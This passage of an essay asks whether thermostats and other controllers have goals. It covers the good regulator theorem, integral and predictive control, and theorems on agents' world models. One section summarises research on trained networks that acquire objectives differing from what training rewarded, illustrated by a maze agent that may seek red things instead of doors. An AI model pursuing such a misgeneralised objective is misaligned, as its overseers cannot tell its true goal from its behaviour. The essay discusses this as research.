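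The "model" in the good regulator theorem is only a rule that assigns an action to each state. "If cold, heat; if hot, cool; otherwise do nothing" is a model of a house in this sense. John Wentworth writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. A regulator that copied its input to its output would count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that the rule could even assign the same action to every state.

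Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to the causes of errors. A thermostat can't respond until the house is cold, so it can never remove all the variation in temperature, and they call this kind of regulation primitive. A cow can respond to the cause. If someone blows icy air at it, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body starts producing heat early, so the temperature in its brain rises without falling first.

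Acting early doesn't require predictions, though. Some heating systems have a sensor on an outside wall and make the radiators hotter as soon as the weather turns cold. They follow a fixed rule, such as one degree hotter in the radiators for each degree colder outside, without calculating what would happen to the house otherwise.

Wentworth also worked out when a regulator does need a real model. Imagine a caretaker who inspects a building in the morning and learns only in the afternoon whether her job is to keep it warm, dry it out or cut its fuel bill. She has to remember anything that might matter for any of them. Suppose she must do the job she gets as well as possible while remembering as little as possible. If the possible jobs are varied enough, what she remembers has to match the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the state of the building after the same inspection.

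The thermostat only ever gets one job, and it acts on its current reading, so Wentworth's result doesn't require it to remember anything.

### A heater that works out the weather

The internal model principle, a result in control theory that Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, comes closer to requiring a real model. It applies to controllers that remove an error completely in the long run and would still do so if the system they controlled changed slightly. Under some strong assumptions, such a controller must contain a part that reproduces the pattern of the disturbances.

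The simplest pattern is a constant one. Suppose it is 0°C outside and a house loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outdoors. It then needs 4 kilowatts to stay at 20°C. A heater that supplied 2 kilowatts for each degree below 20°C would never get it there, because at 20°C the heater would be off. The house would settle at about 18.2°C, where the heater supplies the 3.6 kilowatts that the house loses. Watt's governor has the same fault, so its engine's speed shifts with the workload. The steam valve opens further only if the balls hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine runs more slowly.

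Integral control solves the problem by setting the heater's power according to a running total of past errors. While the house is too cold, the total grows and the power rises. When the house reaches 20°C, the total stops growing but doesn't go back to zero, so the heater keeps supplying 4 kilowatts. If the outside temperature rises to 10°C, the house gets slightly too hot for a while, the total shrinks, and the heater settles at 2 kilowatts.

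An engineer could work out the outdoor temperature from the total, even though the controller has no outdoor sensor:

outdoor temperature = 20 − power / 0.2

If the heater has settled at 3 kilowatts, it must be 5°C outside. So, in a fairly strong sense, part of the controller represents how cold it is outside. If the outdoor temperature rose and fell every day, the indoor temperature would still vary slightly. To eliminate that variation, the controller would need a part that oscillated once every 24 hours.

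Requiring an internal model or search would exclude the on/off thermostat and Watt's governor, but it would include a slightly better thermostat. Kagan and colleagues mention that many modern thermostats use an algorithm called PID, and its integral term (the I) would meet the requirement. It would be strange if such a small improvement gave a thermostat goals.

Integral control also worsens the effect of the stuck thermometer. With the reading stuck below the set point, the total keeps growing, and the power rises with it until the heater reaches its maximum. If that maximum is 10 kilowatts, the formula implies that it is −30°C outside. The total, which stands for the weather, is then badly wrong, and no other part of the controller checks it. Even after someone frees the thermometer, the heating may stay on until the total has come down.

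### Predicting what an action would do

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter test in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. They count a system as an agent if it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions are related to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. They say a thermostat has no such representation.

A robotic gripper does better on this account because it has a model of how the force of its grasp will move an object, and it adjusts its grasp after a failure. People can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently.

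Requiring prediction also excludes the integral controller. Its running total determines how much heat to supply now, but no one could predict from the total alone what the air conditioning would do. The requirement excludes the homeostat too, because it has no information about what a setting does until it tries that setting. Prediction is therefore the weakest of the four requirements to exclude all the simple control loops considered so far.

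A weather-forecasting program predicts very well and has no goals, but it isn't a problem for defenders of the steering test, because it doesn't steer the weather. Systems that both predict and steer are harder cases.

### Searching for the best action

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set the strictest requirement. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the optimizer was the person who designed the cap, because the cap itself doesn't search for ways to keep the water in.

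They were worried about trained networks whose objectives differ from what the training rewarded. Suppose an AI learns to find the doors in a set of mazes where all the doors are red. It might be looking for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same in those mazes either way. If it contains an explicit objective, that objective determines which it is looking for, even before anyone tests it with a blue door.

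This would help with the location claim, because an observer could read the goal from the objective instead of inferring it from the strongest steering. But the observer would have to find that objective in the network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues state that being an optimizer depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour, so a defender who adopts their definition can no longer test for goals from the outside. They also say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

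Abram Demski's response, *Selection vs Control*, gives reasons to doubt that it is necessary. Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimization. In selection, a process tries out and scores a range of options, and only the final choice matters. A program that tests thousands of wedding seating plans works this way. In control, there is only one attempt, and every step counts. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control, because it can't fly ten paths and keep the best.

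How well selection works is much easier to measure, because an observer can compare the chosen seating plan with a random one from the same list. For a missile or a thermostat, the observer has to imagine what would have happened otherwise, which is why baselines were such a problem for the steering measures.

Demski ranks some systems by how much they resemble agents:

1. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors and no way to act.
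2. A thermostat senses errors and corrects them.
3. A plant is like a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, though no single part of it represents a target.
4. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but it probably calculates its course from formulas without comparing alternatives.
5. A chess program has to play each game once, so it is a controller, but it chooses its moves by searching through many possibilities.

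Only the chess program is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Demski objects that their definition excludes powerful controllers along with bottle caps. A missile could use a model of the world to calculate how to achieve an explicit objective, and still have no goal by this definition because it doesn't search. He thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program.

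Some networks play games without any search built in. A commenter on *On Goal-Models*, a blog post from February 2026, describes decision transformers, which learn to predict what happens in recorded games, such as Atari games. To make one play, you tell it that the player eventually wins, and it makes the move it predicts the player will make next. It plays decently even though it doesn't compare moves, has no function that scores outcomes, and may not even provide an estimate of its chance of winning.

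It doesn't always choose the move most likely to win, because it can copy things winners do that don't help them win. If the winning players in its records often slowed down once they were far ahead, it might slow down too early. But people also copy the habits of successful people for bad reasons, and they are still trying to succeed.

A defender of the search requirement could say that such a network may have learned to search without being designed to, and researchers have found signs of planning in some networks that nobody built to plan. But even before anyone knew whether the network searches, someone playing against it would have good reason to say that it was trying to win.

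The post also suggests a deeper problem for the search requirement, which is that selection in people may itself depend on control. In its example of Demski's distinction between the two, a high school student who wants to run a big company is so far from her goal that she has to select a plan, whereas a chief executive mostly keeps the company on course. The post suggests that the standards people select by may come from another control process, in which they keep adjusting their lives to fit an idea of themselves, such as being a good person or a successful one.

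A commenter objects that the student's choice still counts as control, because she will have only one career. A dancer who learned six dances and let her coach pick the best would be a better example of selection. The commenter's usage is closer to Demski's, though Demski also allows for selection inside a controller, when an agent searches through plans in its own model of the world, as the student could be doing.

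The suggestion about identity is speculative, as the post says. But if it is even partly right, the woman saving for a house may have compared hundreds of houses without comparing her reasons for wanting one. Perhaps she has always thought of herself as someone who would own a home. If we required search, her choice of a house would then count as goal-directed, but the terminal goal behind it would not count as a goal.

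### A heating system that plans ahead

Search may not be sufficient for goals either. Some large buildings use model predictive control, in which a computer predicts how the building will respond to different heating plans and chooses the cheapest one that keeps the rooms comfortable. It carries out the first step of that plan, then plans again with new readings.

Suppose a house warms by 1°C in an hour with the heating on and cools by 1°C with it off. It is at 20°C now and has to stay between 19°C and 22°C for the next four hours. Heating costs 20 cents an hour for the first two hours and 60 cents an hour after that. Of the 16 ways to set the heating on or off for each hour, 8 keep the house within those limits. The predictive controller compares the costs of those 8 and picks the cheapest. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on whenever the house is at 19°C.

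| Hour | Cost of heating | Thermostat | Temperature afterwards | Predictive controller | Temperature afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cents | Off | 19°C | On | 21°C |
| 2 | 20 cents | On | 20°C | On | 22°C |
| 3 | 60 cents | Off | 19°C | Off | 21°C |
| 4 | 60 cents | On | 20°C | Off | 20°C |
| **Total** | | **80 cents** | | **40 cents** | |

The predictive controller tracks the temperature, predicts the results of actions it hasn't taken, and searches for the plan that best meets an explicit objective. With a weather forecast, it can also model the disturbances. It therefore meets all four requirements, and it is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But it only regulates the temperature of a house, and most people who doubt that a thermostat has goals would probably doubt that this controller has them too.

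The defender could accept that the controller has a goal. It heats the house in the second hour because this will save money in the fourth, which is much more like the saver putting money aside than like a strip of metal bending. If the thermometer stuck, the controller would have enough information to detect the fault, because the temperature rise it predicted wouldn't appear in the readings. But it would detect the fault only if the engineer had programmed it to compare old predictions with new readings. Otherwise, it would make a new plan every hour from the same wrong temperature.

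If the controller does have a goal, the location claim is wrong about what that goal is. An observer would see the temperature stay between 19°C and 22°C while the daily cost varied with the weather and the price of electricity. The strongest steering would be towards a comfortable house, but the objective inside the controller is to spend as little as possible, and comfort is only a constraint. The engineer could instead have written the program to make the house as comfortable as possible within a budget. In steady weather the two programs might do the same thing.

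An engineer could also remove the search without changing the behaviour, by working out the best action for every situation in advance and storing the answers in a table. Engineers sometimes do this for machines that have to react very quickly. For the house, the table would need at most 16 entries, one for each whole temperature from 19°C to 22°C in each of the four hours. The controller would look up "20°C, first hour" and turn on the heating, as before. If search is necessary for goals, the controller with the table has no goals, even though no test of its behaviour could distinguish it from the one that searches.

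The table soon becomes impractically large, though. With ten possible outdoor temperatures and ten possible prices in each hour, there are 100 million possible forecasts for the four hours, so a table covering all four starting temperatures would need 400 million entries. If a small device handles all these cases well, an observer has good reason to think it calculates its responses rather than looking them up. In Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, a long mechanical description also counted in favour of describing a system as an agent.

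### What general agents must have learned

Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its world. They also proved that an observer can recover this model by watching what the agent does when given different goals. If this works, someone defending steering strength as a test for goals can require an internal model without looking inside the system.

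The proof uses choices between two goals. For example, say a lever sometimes opens a door, and an agent knows how often. You ask the agent to pull the lever 100 times, and it can succeed if the door opens at most 30 times or if it opens more than 30 times, but its first move has to show which result it is going for. Then you ask again with 31, 32 and so on. If a good agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at around 62, the lever probably opens the door about 62% of the time. You can reconstruct how the agent's world works by asking similar questions about every action in every situation.

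The theorem assumes that:

- the world has a finite number of states, and some series of actions leads from each state to every other;
- the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, and don't change over time;
- the agent has at least two actions available, can see the whole state of the world, and doesn't choose at random;
- for every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

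The error in the recovered probability of any event then has a limit:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability. If P is 0.5, n is 101 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.07. If the agent is only half as successful as it could be, this limit rises to 0.1. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its world if it can pursue goals with many steps. But the agent may know little about rare events. If P is 0.01, the limit for a perfect agent is 0.014, which is larger than P itself.

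Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents violated the last assumption because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a small average error, which roughly halved when the agents could handle goals with four times as many steps.

They also proved that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern what happens immediately after its next action. An agent can achieve such goals perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. This fits the thermostat, which would switch the same way whether the heating warmed the house by half a degree an hour or by three.

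*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything or that sometimes choose at random. It also proves that less general agents already contain enough information for an observer to compute a model of their world.

These theorems give a defender reason to care about generality, since wide success is evidence of a model even when the observer can't look for one. They don't show that a narrow system lacks a model, so the snail kite may still have an excellent model of its marsh. They also don't show that an agent uses its model to plan, and Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent contains the information.

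The method is harder to use on systems with goals of their own, because the agent has to pursue every goal it is given, and most of those goals are pointless. The woman saving for a house might pull a lever a few times when asked, but she would soon stop, and we could infer very little about what she knew from her choices.

### Two recent proposals

Two recent proposals exclude thermostats because of how they process information. Neither requires search, and both are about agency and not goals in particular.

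Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes. Class I systems respond only to their current input. Class II systems have memory but always follow the same rule. In Class III, what the system does also changes the rule it will follow next:

output = rule(input), and then new rule = G(old rule, output)

G is a fixed way of updating the rule. Under this proposal, only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough.

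Kagan and colleagues put thermostats in Class I, but they also list a bang-bang thermostat, which switches fully on or off, as an example of Class II. The confusion is understandable, because many thermostats turn the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Between those temperatures, whether the heating is on depends on what happened earlier, and they treat this dependence as a sign of memory. Their simulation doesn't clear up the confusion, because the switch in their model thermostat goes on and off at regular intervals regardless of its input, more like a timer.

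Either way, an ordinary thermostat isn't in Class III. But industrial controllers that tune themselves to a kiln or a fish tank probably are, because they change their rule in response to the results of their first few actions. Kagan and colleagues' own example of Class III is an electrical component that adjusts its sensitivity based on its recent activity. So their condition excludes the simplest control loops but includes slightly more complicated ones, as the internal model principle did.

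*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (September 2026) requires five things of an agent: lasting commitments, perception, a judgement of what matters, a choice within limits, and feedback that can change what it does. A thermostat fails the third requirement because it only compares the current temperature with a set point. To pass, a system must use more than its current input, such as a memory or a prediction of what an action would do, and must weigh how much the situation matters instead of applying a fixed cutoff.

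A chatbot with no memory between conversations fails for the same reason, even if it refuses harmful requests and asks sensible questions. A similar assistant barely passes if it remembers earlier conversations and considers the consequences of a risky action before taking it.

The predictive heating controller would probably pass too, because it uses a model of the house and compares how much each plan would cost. But if its model never changed, it would always follow the same rule. Kagan and colleagues would then put it in Class II and say it wasn't an agent. An engineer could move it into Class III by having it update its model each night from the day's temperatures.
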